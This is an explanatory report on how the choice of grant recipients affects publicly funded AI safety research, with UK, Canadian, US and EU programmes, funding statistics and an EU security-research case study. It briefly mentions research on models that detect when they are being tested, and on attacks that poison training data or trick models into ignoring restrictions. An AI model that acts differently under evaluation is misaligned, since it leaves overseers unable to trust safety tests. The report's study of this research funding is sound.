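# How the identity of grant recipients shapes the direction of publicly funded AI safety research

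## How research money reaches its recipients, and how recipients could steer it

Governments and charitable foundations pay universities, companies, research institutes and non-profit organisations to study how to make artificial intelligence (AI) safe and secure. Funders usually award the money through competitions, in which they announce what they will support, organisations apply, and the funders choose among them. The recipients are the organisations that win the money and do the research. The research agenda is how money and effort are divided among questions and methods. Does the choice of recipients change the agenda, and in particular, does funding established firms shift it towards those firms' own priorities?

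It is not obvious how much recipients can steer publicly funded research. A company that sells AI models has a commercial reason to care about tests it can run before a release, and less reason to spend five years studying how patients come to depend on a chatbot. If offered public money, it may well propose the tests. But the funder writes the terms, and can require a company that accepts the money to do the patient study.

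Large AI firms sometimes contribute to public research programmes instead of receiving money from them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, runs a fund called the Alignment Project, which awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. OpenAI and Microsoft joined as co-funders, meaning organisations that add money, computing power or access to models to a public programme. Mia Glaese, a research vice-president at OpenAI, said in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* that the company joined because the field needs independent teams that test different assumptions and approaches. A co-funder may still influence the research agenda, but in a different way from a recipient.

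### The steps of an award

Officials first draft a programme, which fixes broad aims and a budget. The European Commission drew up the 2025–2027 strategic plan for Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, with member states, the European Parliament and more than 2,000 stakeholders and citizens, according to *The second Horizon Europe strategic plan 2025-2027* (European Commission, 2024). The plan guides the later work programmes, according to UKRO's *Horizon Europe*, and these contain the calls. Future applicants can take part in a consultation like this one, but their influence at this stage depends on whether their suggestions survive, which the number of contributors does not show.

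A call is a funder's published invitation to apply. In a specified call the funder names the technology or problem, while in an open call applicants propose the topic, so the wording alone can decide how much freedom a recipient has. The Alignment Project's call falls between the two. It poses two broad challenges, to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them and to design systems that do not attempt them, followed by questions for each discipline. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* says that it covers some fields in more detail than others largely because the institute's staff or their collaborators have worked on them. It also refers applicants who want ideas to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood Research. Applicants may propose something that is on no list, but a team whose problem is already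 listed has less to explain.

The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, written for the 2025 round, sets out a two-stage review. Applicants first send a short expression of interest, with a problem statement of at most 500 words and up to five earlier research outputs. Assessors judge its relevance, feasibility, originality and practical use, and whether the team has the expertise and track record to deliver. Shortlisted applicants then spend four weeks reworking the proposal with a research sponsor assigned by the institute. A panel independent of the sponsors scores the result, and each co-funder may also score it by its own criteria. This gives a company in the coalition a say in who receives grants, though how much of a say depends on the weight its scores carry.

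According to the UK AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*, the institute received over 300 applications for its Systemic AI Safety Grants, which concern the effects of AI on infrastructure and society. More than 150 outside reviewers narrowed the applications to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and the institute itself chose the final 20.

After the award, recipients sign a funding agreement, carry out the research and submit a final report. The payment terms can affect who applies. The Alignment Project pays monthly in arrears, against milestones, and allows payment in advance only in exceptional circumstances. A university can easily cover a month of salaries before being paid, but this may be harder for a non-profit with two employees.

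Earlier winners return to the next funding round with results to show. Lock-in is the tendency of one award to raise the chance of later awards from the same programme. In *Spurring Science*, Schoeberl and Dohmen (2023) examined US federal grants that began between 2017 and May 2023 and found that 61% of AI grant recipients were repeat recipients, compared with 70% across all fields. They suspect that working relationships between agencies and recipients explain part of this repetition. The 61% figure alone cannot establish lock-in because it counts whole institutions, and a large university with many good researchers would win repeatedly even if reviewers did not consider past awards.

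### Grants, contracts and prizes

A federal grant gives its recipient more say over how the work proceeds than a procurement contract, under which the recipient delivers what the agency ordered. Under the U.S. Code's *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements* (2021), an agency uses a procurement contract when it mainly wants to acquire property or services for the government's own benefit. It uses a grant when it wants to support a public purpose and does not expect to be substantially involved in the work, and a cooperative agreement when it does expect to be.

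*Prize competitions*, from the GSA (the US government's central service agency), explains that with a grant or contract an agency chooses an organisation and pays it as the work goes on, whereas a prize rewards work that someone has already finished. Prizes also come with fewer instructions and can attract people from outside the subject. However, entrants have to fund the work themselves, which some can do more easily than others.

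US prize law also limits the influence of donors and competitors. The U.S. Code's *Prize competitions* requires agencies to consult widely, inside and outside government, when they select topics. It bars judges from having a financial interest in any entrant. Agencies may accept private money for a prize but may not give the donor special consideration in return. The Alignment Project, a British fund under different rules, allows its donors more influence by letting each of them score applications.

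### Who the recipients are

The Alignment Project accepts applications from three types of organisation. An academic institution is one that can receive money from its own country's research funding agency. A non-profit is a registered legal entity that works for a public or social benefit. A for-profit is primarily a commercial entity and must accept additional terms. Public laboratories and research institutes are harder to classify, and many projects involve more than one type of organisation. In the Systemic AI Safety Grants, for example, King's College London shares an award with two companies, Seabot Maritime and Frontier Robotics.

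Counting companies is also a poor way to count incumbents, the established organisations that already hold a large share of a market or of past awards. By this definition, a university with a long run of awards can be an incumbent in a grant programme while a ten-person start-up is not. Schoeberl and Dohmen found that industry received 23% of federal AI grants, against 6% of grants in all other fields together. Of the 61% of firms for which they could find company data, 78% had 100 employees or fewer. The true proportion is probably higher, because their database covers small firms less well than large ones. Large companies won fewer grants, but those grants were worth substantially more, so measuring how much of a programme goes to incumbents requires counting money as well as awards. These figures cover AI research in general, of which safety is a small part, and they stop in 2023.

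### What counts as AI safety research

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, separate the two fields by intent. AI safety concerns unintended harm, such as wrong medical advice from a system whose training data had gaps. AI security concerns deliberate attacks, such as stealing a model, poisoning its training data or tricking it into ignoring its restrictions. They compare the two to protecting a message from random noise and from tampering. A checksum, a short number that the sender computes from the text, lets the receiver detect corruption by noise. But an intelligent adversary can alter the text and recompute the number, so protection against tampering requires a secret key. The two problems call for different tools, and often for different specialists.

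Safety and security also overlap. An attacker who takes control of a self-driving car can make it crash, which turns a security failure into a safety failure. Usage varies too. Lin and colleagues point out that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use under safety. They would prefer a strict division, partly so that funders can decide how much to spend on each. Public programmes seldom separate the two. The Alignment Project invites work on "safety and security risks from misaligned AI systems", where misaligned means pursuing aims that the designers did not intend. Tracing the funding therefore requires a broad definition of AI safety research, with security identified separately where a programme concerns only attacks.

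Safety research in this wide sense can usefully be divided by stage. Pre-deployment research is done before a model's release and includes alignment and testing. Deployment-stage research studies the effects of models in use, such as misinformation, medical errors or dependence. Most of the Systemic AI Safety Grants funded deployment-stage research, including work on AI in hospitals, courts and high-hazard industry.

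### A formula for the agenda

A little algebra shows when the mix of recipients can matter. Let A_t be the share of a programme's money that goes to topic t. Let w_k be the share of the money that recipients of type k receive, and p_kt the share of their money that those recipients spend on topic t. Then

A_t = Σ_k (w_k × p_kt)

where the sum runs over all types of recipient.

Suppose that in an invented programme, firms spend 70% of their awards on pre-deployment testing and universities spend 40%. If firms receive 20% of the money and universities the rest, testing gets 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.46, or 46% of the programme. If the firms' share rises to 60%, testing gets 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.58, or 58%. Tripling the firms' share of the money therefore raises testing's share by 12 percentage points.

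With two types, the change is always the shift in the money multiplied by the difference between the types, here 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. If the types do not differ, the change is zero. For example, if the funder had issued a specified call for testing and enforced it, firms and universities would both spend 100% of their awards on testing, and changing the mix of recipients would not alter that figure. The identity of recipients therefore affects the distribution of topics only if the types still differ under the same call, and how much real firms and universities differ would have to be measured. They may also use different methods on the same topic, in which case the same calculation applies with t standing for a method.

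The calculation assumes that firms will still spend 70% on testing when their share of the money triples. That figure is an average from past recipients, so it is only a rough guide to what the next recipients will do. The additional money may go to firms quite unlike the first ones, or the same firms may run out of testing projects and turn to something else.

### Counting recipients and counting topics

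Economists measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the firms' squared market shares. The same index can measure how concentrated a research programme's funding is. If three recipients get 60%, 20% and 20% of the money, the index is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.44. Its inverse, 1/0.44, or about 2.3, is the effective number of recipients. This means the programme is as concentrated as one that divided its money equally among 2.3 organisations.

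Competition authorities square percentages instead of fractions, so the same programme would score 4,400 out of 10,000 on their scale. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* sets the threshold for a highly concentrated market at 1,800. That threshold is meant for judging mergers, and there is no particular reason to apply it to research.

A low concentration index can also mislead. Ten recipients with 10% each score 0.1, an effective number of ten, even if all ten are writing tests for the same kind of model failure. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (van Dam, 2019) divides diversity into three parts: how many types there are, how evenly things are spread across them, and how much the types differ from one another. The concentration index measures only the first two.

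Van Dam's remedy, borrowed from ecology, is to divide the diversity of the whole by the average diversity of its parts. If all ten recipients study the same topic, the programme and each recipient have one effective topic, so the ratio is 1, however much the recipients differ in other ways. If each studies a different topic, the ratio is 10. If each spreads its money evenly over the same ten topics, the programme covers ten topics but so does each recipient, and the ratio is again 1. In that case the agenda is broad, but replacing one recipient with another would not change it.

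### Selection and redirection

Suppose a laboratory wins a grant for research on attacks against AI models, and 60% of its papers over the next three years deal with such attacks, compared with 20% at laboratories without the grant. The funder may have chosen the laboratory because it already worked mostly on attacks. This is selection, in which the agenda changes because the funder picks recipients who already have certain interests or methods. Or the laboratory may have dropped other work to obtain or keep the money, which is redirection.

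Comparing funded with unfunded researchers cannot distinguish these, since both produce the same correlation. Causation can also run backwards, because funders tend to reward past output. *Political Hegemony, Imitation Isomorphism, and Project Familiarity* (2024) raises this problem for studies of how funding affects productivity. Comparing a laboratory's work before and after an award helps somewhat, but the laboratory may have changed direction a year early to become a plausible applicant, or it may have been following a trend that would have led it to the same work without the grant. The 2024 paper recommends instrumental variables, hard-to-find outside factors that change a researcher's chance of funding but have no other connection with the research.

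The better evidence comes from outside AI and points mostly towards selection. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used data from the US National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research, to estimate how scientists respond to targeted calls for proposals. It took a substantial amount of money to move a scientist even slightly off their usual topic. More money attracted more applicants, but how closely the call matched a scientist's earlier work mattered far more. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity to the call had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

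In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) surveyed professors at major US research institutions. They offered each a hypothetical grant and asked how it would change the professor's work, setting the grant's size and length at random so that selection could not distort the answers. Changes of 15 to 30% in size or length changed the probability of choosing a given strategy, such as riskier projects or ones further from current work, by only 1 to 2 percentage points. Myers and Tham conclude that grant design affects who seeks the money more than what recipients do with it. However, the professors only stated their intentions, and the experiment varied the grants' size and length but not their topic. Myers and Tham also cite contrary evidence that biomedical scientists with long, flexible grants from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute were more likely to change direction than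 scientists with ordinary federal grants.

If AI researchers are as reluctant to change topics as medical researchers, choosing a recipient is nearly the same as choosing a topic, and the mix of recipients matters a good deal. But a narrow call for proposals would then attract mainly people who already do that work, so what looks like the recipients' influence may have begun with whoever wrote the call. AI researchers may also find it easier to change topics than medical researchers do. A biologist who changes topic may need new equipment and years of training, while someone who tests language models can sometimes move to a related question with the same computers and much of the same code.

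## Who receives government money for AI safety research

Most awards from government programmes specifically for AI safety research go to universities and research institutes. Large AI companies earn a lot of public money, but mainly by selling products, and they are donors to the UK's Alignment Project. The evidence is best for Britain, where the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, publish the names of many of the people they pay. This evidence mostly shows how many awards were made, because these funders seldom publish the value of each one.

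### The Alignment Project: funders and selection

According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund began in July 2025 with over £15 million and reached £27 million in February 2026, when OpenAI, Microsoft and four other partners joined. This is a large sum for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest charitable funder, spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight work in 2024.

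Sixteen organisations back the fund. Six are public bodies or research organisations: UK AISI itself, ARIA, UK Research and Innovation, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, and the AI safety institute in Australia's industry department. Four are technology companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other six are foundations, charitable funds and investors: Schmidt Sciences, Renaissance Philanthropy, Halcyon Futures, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, the Safe AI Fund and Sympatico Ventures.

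OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total and enough for roughly 12 projects of average size. Amazon contributed £5 million in cloud computing credits at the launch, according to Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* reports that OpenAI has said its money will only increase the number of projects and will not influence which ones the fund chooses. This is fairly believable for the first round because full proposals were due on 15 October 2025, four months before the government announced OpenAI's contribution. Anthropic and Amazon joined at the launch, so the dates don't provide the same reassurance about them.

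The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, which are spread over eight countries according to the UK government. About one in eight applications passed the first stage, and about three in five of those won a grant, so most of the selection happened early. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the research sponsors judge the expressions of interest and later coach the shortlisted teams. The independent panel sees only the applications that the sponsors let through. The sponsors are therefore probably better placed than any recipient or donor to shape the portfolio according to their own preferences.

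The fund also has an advisory board that guides its direction and research focus. Its members are mostly academics, but include Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the non-profit Redwood Research, and a member of OpenAI's board. Another adviser, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the 60 grants. His role directly links a recipient to the people who guide the fund's agenda, though advising on a fund's direction is different from choosing its grants, and UK AISI's reviewers consider conflicts of interest from the first stage onwards.

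### What the fund asks of companies

Companies may apply to the Alignment Project, but on worse terms than universities. Only some of the co-funders accept applications from for-profit companies, so companies compete for less money. They may also face extra checks.

British subsidy law adds another limit. An organisation that sells goods or services on a market counts as an enterprise, and an enterprise may be ineligible if it has received more than £315,000 in small subsidies classed as "minimal financial assistance" over three fiscal years. The limit does not generally apply to universities and charities, so in effect it restricts repeat funding only for businesses. The sums involved would matter little to a company such as OpenAI, but the rule matters more to a small safety start-up that has already had one or two public grants.

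The Alignment Project's licensing terms may also deter some firms. Recipients keep the intellectual property they develop, but they must give the project a free, worldwide licence that it can pass on to others. A university group that intends to publish everything loses little under these terms, but a start-up whose whole value lies in one method might well decline the funding.

Companies can also benefit through venture capital, which private investors in the coalition can put into commercial alignment work. Firms funded this way will not appear in a count of grants.

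Other conditions favour people who are already equipped to do the work they propose. The fund does not pay for training because it expects teams to have the necessary skills before they start. Lead applicants need an employment contract with the host organisation for the length of the grant, which rules out most PhD students. UK AISI originally wanted projects to begin within two weeks of signing, which left little time to recruit. The fund therefore influences research mainly through its choice of recipients, who can hardly use the money to retrain.

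### Who won, and for what

Public descriptions of ten of the 60 projects show what kinds of teams won grants. University researchers lead four of the ten. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying the economics of rules, incentives and information to AI. They are modelling how a system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time, and studying what a system should remember and deliberately forget, a choice that designers of human institutions never have.

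At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are studying optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. Silverstein and Ganguli are testing one whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, hoping this would let developers steer training away from misaligned solutions. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more awards at the university. Ben Van Roy is building a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system. John Duchi leads a team working out what data AI agents need to reflect honest human preferences.

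Research institutes received five of the ten grants. A team at the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen is investigating whether models can detect when they are being tested, which would make safety tests unreliable. The grant pays for five full-time researchers for two years. At the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), Linglong Kong is testing a statistical method for correcting misbehaviour through continuing training, and Bei Jiang is developing ways to measure failures so rare that ordinary tests miss them. The other two grants went to researchers at the Vector Institute in Toronto.

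The tenth is LawZero's. Its system, Scientist AI, has one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The system also tracks where its information came from and how much to trust it.

None of the ten is a company, but they are not a random sample of the 60. Universities tend to announce their grants and a five-person firm may not, so the other 50 could well include companies. It would be more surprising if they included one of the four corporate donors.

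Eight of the ten projects have published topics, and almost all concern how to build, train or test a model. Only the economists look much beyond the model, to the rules that surround systems in use. None of the eight is about misinformation or medical errors. So when a call is for alignment research, a portfolio of academics and non-profits can be as concentrated on pre-deployment work as one would expect a portfolio of AI companies to be. Grants may also do more than select researchers who already work on a topic. The economists kept their usual methods but applied them to a problem that most economists do not study, and the money may have influenced that choice.

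Companies can also influence the work by publishing first, since outside researchers may then take up their questions, whoever funds those researchers. One early paper, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), acknowledges grants from the Alignment Project and from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). It examines aligning models by training them on suitable material partway through their development, and it cites work that OpenAI and Anthropic had posted on their research blogs a few months earlier.

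### £27 million, and a second round

Official statements differ on whether the £27 million was available or already awarded. In February 2026, UK AISI and the government both described it as money available for research and announced 60 projects. UK AISI later wrote in *The Alignment Project* that over £27 million had been awarded to more than 60 projects in the first round. Since the number of projects also rose, the most likely explanation is that UK AISI committed the remaining money after February.

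The later figure is plausible because £27 million over 60 projects averages £450,000 each, which is within the grant range of £50,000 to £1 million. But the total may include computing credits as well as cash, since neither announcement separates the two.

The UK AI Security Institute promised a second round of the Alignment Project for the summer of 2026, and in March it was still telling applicants to expect one. It has since told them that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to run "further academic grant programs". The word "academic" suggests that companies may receive little from those programmes. The institute has given no public reason for the change. Without a second round, nobody can tell whether the first winners would have had an advantage, so the Alignment Project provides no evidence on lock-in so far.

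### The institute's smaller grants

UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists all recipients of the Systemic AI Safety Grants. Universities are the first-named organisation in 17 of the 20 grants, which are worth up to £200,000 each. The first-named organisations in the other three are the Alan Turing Institute, a research centre of the Health and Safety Executive (Britain's workplace safety regulator), and one company, Newton's Tree. A few other small firms are partners. No developer of frontier models (the most capable AI systems) is on the list.

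Money is not very concentrated among these recipients. Oxford leads three of the grants, Edinburgh and King's College London lead two each, and 13 organisations lead one. If every grant is worth the same, the concentration index introduced earlier is

(3² + 2² + 2² + 13 × 1²) / 20² = 30/400 = 0.075

and its inverse gives about 13 effective recipients. The maximum would be 20, with a different leader for every grant.

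Newton's Tree is an exception because its project concerns the use and oversight of language models in clinical work. If commercial motives alone determined who studied what, we would expect universities to do this kind of deployment-stage research. The company had a reason to propose it, since a plan to test models before release would have fitted the funding call badly. One firm is not much evidence, but both it and the academics in the Alignment Project are doing the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

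Industry had some influence over the choice of winners. Siân John, chief technology officer of the cybersecurity company NCC Group, chaired the expert panel, though UK AISI had the final say.

The institute's Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offers £50,000 to £200,000 for work on attacks, misuse and safeguards. UK AISI's *Grants* invites researchers at academic institutions and non-profit organisations to apply. Proposals should also "offer research that would not otherwise occur without this funding". A university group with no other sponsor easily meets that condition, but a large AI developer would struggle to meet it, even if companies were eligible, because it could usually pay for the work itself.

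### ARIA's programmes

ARIA has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme on mathematical guarantees of safety. The plan is for people, and later AI systems, to write a formal model of some part of the world, such as a power network, and a precise statement of what must not happen there. An AI system then proposes a way to control the network and supplies a proof that its proposal meets the requirement. A much simpler program can check the proof, so the operator does not have to trust the AI that wrote it.

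The theory part of the programme funds work on the languages in which people would write such models and proofs. University teams lead 12 of the first 17 projects listed in ARIA's *Funded projects*. Two go to independent researchers and three to small research organisations: the Association of Long Term Existence and Resilience, Topos Research UK and the Glasgow Lab for AI Verification. Many of the projects draw on category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics in which commercial AI laboratories have shown little interest. Few people outside this small community could do the work, so choosing the method and choosing the recipients are almost the same decision.

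Oxford leads three of these 17 projects and three of the Systemic AI Safety Grants, which makes it the closest thing to an incumbent in British AI safety funding, at least by number of awards. But a different Oxford group holds each of the six awards. This looks more like the result of a large university having many strong researchers than of one laboratory winning repeatedly because it has won before.

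Companies had a better chance in the part of Safeguarded AI that turns the theory into usable software. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, the agency invited companies of any size to apply, as well as universities, charities and individuals. It planned to divide £14.2 million among three to six teams, or about £2.4 million to £4.7 million each, and to decide after a year whether each team should continue. For another part of the programme, ARIA sought economists, lawyers and other social scientists to work on how society should govern the technology.

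ARIA intended its largest award for a different kind of organisation. The single grant of £18 million, almost a third of the programme's budget, was meant for a group that would develop the necessary machine learning. Under ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), neither for-profit companies nor universities could host the group directly. ARIA also wanted strong governance to keep the organisation's decisions in line with the programme's public mission.

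Nobody received the £18 million. In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA (2025) explained that it had stopped the competition because general-purpose models were improving so fast. It expected many of the abilities the new group was supposed to develop to arrive anyway, and thought it more likely than not that it would have chosen no winner. AI companies thus changed the direction of a public safety programme without receiving or asking for any of its money, which an analysis of awards alone would miss.

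A second ARIA programme, Scaling Trust, has nearly £50 million to make AI agents deal with one another securely, which is closer to security than to alignment. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists its first recipients in 2026, who are more mixed than those of Safeguarded AI. Seven projects build tools. Researchers at Cambridge and Edinburgh lead three of them, and smaller organisations, including the RDI Foundation and the manufacturing technology firm Matta, lead the other four. Two more teams are working on theory, one of them on models that produce a checkable proof along with each answer. ARIA requires open-source results by default. It awards new grants every quarter, so the mix of recipients may change quickly.

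### Canada, the United States and the European Union

Canada's four awards in the Alignment Project came through the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme, which CIFAR runs. The two recipients at Amii each receive $165,000 for one year and may get a second year (Amii, 2026). All four recipients already held Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, which go to leading AI researchers, so CIFAR chose people it was already supporting. That could reflect lock-in, an eligibility rule, or CIFAR having given chairs to most of the obvious candidates in a small field. Australia's institute is a funder of the Alignment Project.

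In 2023, the US National Science Foundation announced $10.9 million of awards to university-led teams under a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. It ran the programme with two foundations, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, which shared the cost.

The European Commission has used procurement for some of its safety work. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with assessing the risks of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. This work is safety research, or very close to it, but the Commission sets the topic.

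### US grants for AI in general, 2017 to 2023

Industry received 23% of the 19,459 American grants for AI of all kinds that Schoeberl and Dohmen counted, about four times its share in other fields. The count is out of date, since it ends a year before the UK government announced its first AI safety grants and before most of the growth in commercial AI.

The share of academic recipients was roughly the same in AI as in other fields, so companies took the place of the hospitals, non-profits and government laboratories that receive a good part of federal grants in those fields.

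Who received the money depended heavily on the funder. Seven of the ten agencies that gave the highest share of their AI grants to industry belonged to the Department of Defense, while the Department of Agriculture and the Environmental Protection Agency gave all of theirs to universities. The mix of recipients across the whole government could therefore change because different agencies were spending, even if no agency changed how it divided its grants. Comparing companies' topics with universities' topics in such data would also be misleading, because the defence agencies chose the topics as well as the recipients.

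Few of the firms in this count were incumbents in any commercial sense. Among those for which Schoeberl and Dohmen found staff numbers, almost half had between 11 and 50 employees, and a fifth had ten or fewer. The money tells a similar story. AI accounted for 23% of the grants that industry received but only 11% of their value, $4.39 billion, so an average AI grant to a company was worth about half as much as the average grant to a company in any field. (The two figures of 23% are a coincidence: one is industry's share of AI grants, the other AI's share of industry grants.)

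Repeat recipients were less common in AI than across all federal grants, so AI looks somewhat more open to newcomers than other subjects. For AI safety, these figures are useful mainly as a warning that other governments' grants for AI research may not follow the British pattern.

### Contracts with AI companies

The largest AI companies receive government money mostly as suppliers. In the summer of 2025, the US Department of Defense made agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. At that maximum, a single agreement would be worth more than five times the whole Alignment Project, though the department may spend much less.

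These agreements fund prototypes that put advanced AI to military and administrative use. They are not meant to produce safety research, though the companies may have to do some testing to make the prototypes reliable. A firm may also spend part of its revenue on its own safety team, but the firm chooses what that team studies.

Whether incumbents receive most of the money therefore depends on which spending is counted. If all public spending on AI counts, a few large contracts can easily outweigh hundreds of grants. Counting only spending intended for safety research excludes these contracts and most of the money that goes to large developers. The narrower definition is the right one for studying how recipients shape a research agenda, because a government that buys a chatbot for its staff is not pursuing a research agenda.

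Research funding and commerce are not always separate. A contract to test a model for dangerous abilities, such as the European Commission's, both buys a service and pays for safety research. Amazon's £5 million in cloud credits is a gift to the Alignment Project, but researchers can spend the credits only on Amazon's services, and some may keep paying for those services after the credits run out.

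| Programme | Amount | Main recipients | Role of AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Over £27 million for more than 60 projects | Universities and research institutes, among the ten projects described here | Four co-funders; companies may apply to some funders |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | 20 grants of up to £200,000 | Universities, first-named in 17 | One small firm leads a grant and a few are partners |
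| UK AISI Challenge Fund | £50,000 to £200,000 per grant | Academic and non-profit applicants | Not among the invited applicants |
| ARIA Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Universities, for the theory | Eligible for the software work; their progress led ARIA to cancel an £18 million award |
| ARIA Scaling Trust | Nearly £50 million | Universities, foundations and small firms | No large developer leads a tool-building project |
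| Canadian awards in the Alignment Project | $165,000 each for the two at Amii | Research institutes | Co-funders of the wider project |
| US Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $10.9 million (2023) | Universities | None as lead recipients |
| US federal AI grants, 2017 to May 2023 | 19,459 grants | Universities; industry received 23% | Recipients, most of them small |
| US defence agreements, 2025 | Up to $200 million each | Four large AI companies | Suppliers of products |

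Incumbent firms do not receive most of the money from the British, Canadian and US safety grants in the table. Most of the money in the defence agreements does go to such firms, but those agreements do not fund safety research. Companies did unusually well in the older US grants, but most of them were small, so it is at best half true that incumbent firms received most of that money. Some universities, especially Oxford, could more reasonably be called incumbents, and these programmes do not limit how much they can win.

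## How recipients helped write the European Union's security research programme

In the British programmes, AI companies added money and computing credits to funds that officials had already set up. In EU security research, large defence and electronics companies advised the European Commission, the EU's executive, on how much to spend and what to study before any full programme existed. Several of these companies later became the programme's largest corporate recipients. The programme covered terrorism, borders, infrastructure and disasters, not AI safety.

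### The first Group of Personalities

In 2003 the Commission asked a "Group of Personalities" to propose principles and priorities for a European security research programme. Philippe Busquin, the commissioner for research, and Erkki Liikanen, the commissioner for enterprise, chaired it. *Research for a Secure Europe* (2004), the group's report, lists eight heads of security companies, four members of the European Parliament, four heads of research institutes, two defence ministry officials and two former national leaders. The heads of several international organisations also took part.

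The companies were EADS (now Airbus), Finmeccanica (now Leonardo), BAE Systems, Thales, Indra, Siemens, Diehl and Ericsson Microwave Systems. One of the institutes was TNO, a Dutch applied research organisation that later won a great deal of the money. The list includes no police force, border agency or civil liberties group.

Statewatch, a civil liberties organisation that monitors EU security policy, reported that the group first met on 6 October 2003 and planned only two meetings. Each member had a "sherpa" to do the detailed work, so staff probably did much of the drafting.

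The group set out four questions for choosing research topics: what the threats are, what missions would counter them, what capabilities those missions need, and which technologies provide those capabilities. In one of its examples, terrorism leads to border control, border control to the detection of people and cargo, and detection to radar, thermal and acoustic sensors. The last step always produces a technology, and there is no step for asking whether better police training, for example, would do more than a better sensor. The group accepted that policing, intelligence and diplomacy would usually matter at least as much as military means, but it didn't propose a programme to study them.

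The group based its proposed budget on spending in the United States, which was putting about $1.2 billion a year, or a little over $4 per person, into early-stage homeland security research. The same rate for 450 million Europeans gives roughly $1.8 billion a year. Allowing for what national governments already spent, the group asked for an EU programme of at least €1 billion a year, on top of existing research budgets. That figure reflects how far Europe lagged behind US spending and is a poor guide to what the research problems would cost to solve.

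The Group of Personalities also wanted the EU to pay up to 100% of a project's costs where governments would be the main buyers. It wanted projects to go as far as working demonstrators but stop short of finished products. It said reviewers should favour technologies with several uses, including civil and military ones, and future customers should help judge proposals. It also recommended a permanent advisory board, with industry among its members, to prepare the research agenda.

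### From advice to a funded programme

When the group began work, the Commission had already proposed a pilot phase with a budget of €65 million over three years, according to Times Higher Education's *European industry leaders and EU policymakers meet to plan for security research*, so the idea of an EU programme did not come from the companies. The Commission published its plan for the pilot in February 2004. The group's report followed in March, just after the Madrid train bombings, according to European Sources Online's *Europe discusses the need for a strategy for security research, April 2004* (2004).

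According to Statewatch's *Market Forces* (2017), the February plan essentially reproduced the group's recommendations, which the public could not read until a month later. Statewatch opposes much of what the programme funded, and its wording reflects this, but the order of publication is not in dispute.

Statewatch also notes that the Commission based the pilot on the treaty article about industrial competitiveness, when it could have used the one about research, and consulted neither the Parliament nor the member states before committing the money. By Statewatch's count, the pilot funded 39 projects, 23 of them led by companies that mainly sold military equipment. *Final Evaluation of Security Research under the Seventh Framework Programme* (Simmonds, Teichler and colleagues, 2015), which the Commission paid for, counts only 23 collaborative projects, with a budget of €45 million, so Statewatch's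 total probably includes smaller supporting studies.

Three of the group's companies, Thales, BAE Systems and EADS, also presented their ideas on European security at an event whose audience included many smaller firms that might respond to the calls, according to SpaceRef's *Space researchers respond to EU Security initiative*. Small firms hoping to join a consortium would have had good reason to pay attention to those ideas.

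In 2005 the Commission created the advisory board that the group had recommended. Member states held 18 of the 50 seats, the defence and security industries 14, and academics and research institutes another 14. The European Defence Agency and Europol, the EU's police agency, had one each. The last two went to bodies that the Commission described as civil liberty groups and think tanks, a label that Statewatch disputes. Busquin, the group's former co-chair, was by then a member of the European Parliament. According to Parltrack, a website that follows the Parliament's procedures, he drafted the industry and research committee's opinion on a 2005 resolution about security research.

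The board reported in September 2006, and the full programme began the next year as a €1.4 billion theme within the Seventh Framework Programme (FP7), the EU's research programme for 2007 to 2013. Statewatch compares the theme's seven areas with the board's proposals and finds counterparts for five: protecting citizens, protecting infrastructure, securing borders, responding to crises and linking security systems. It finds none for "security and society" or the coordination of research. The five matching areas received about 85% of the money, based on rounded figures in the final evaluation.

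But the companies did not get everything they wanted. FP7's security theme had about €200 million a year, a fifth of the minimum the Group of Personalities had recommended. The group had hoped to bridge civil and military research, but the theme funded only civil research. The EU also paid only 71% of the projects' total costs. The advisers had more success with the programme's structure than with its size or terms.

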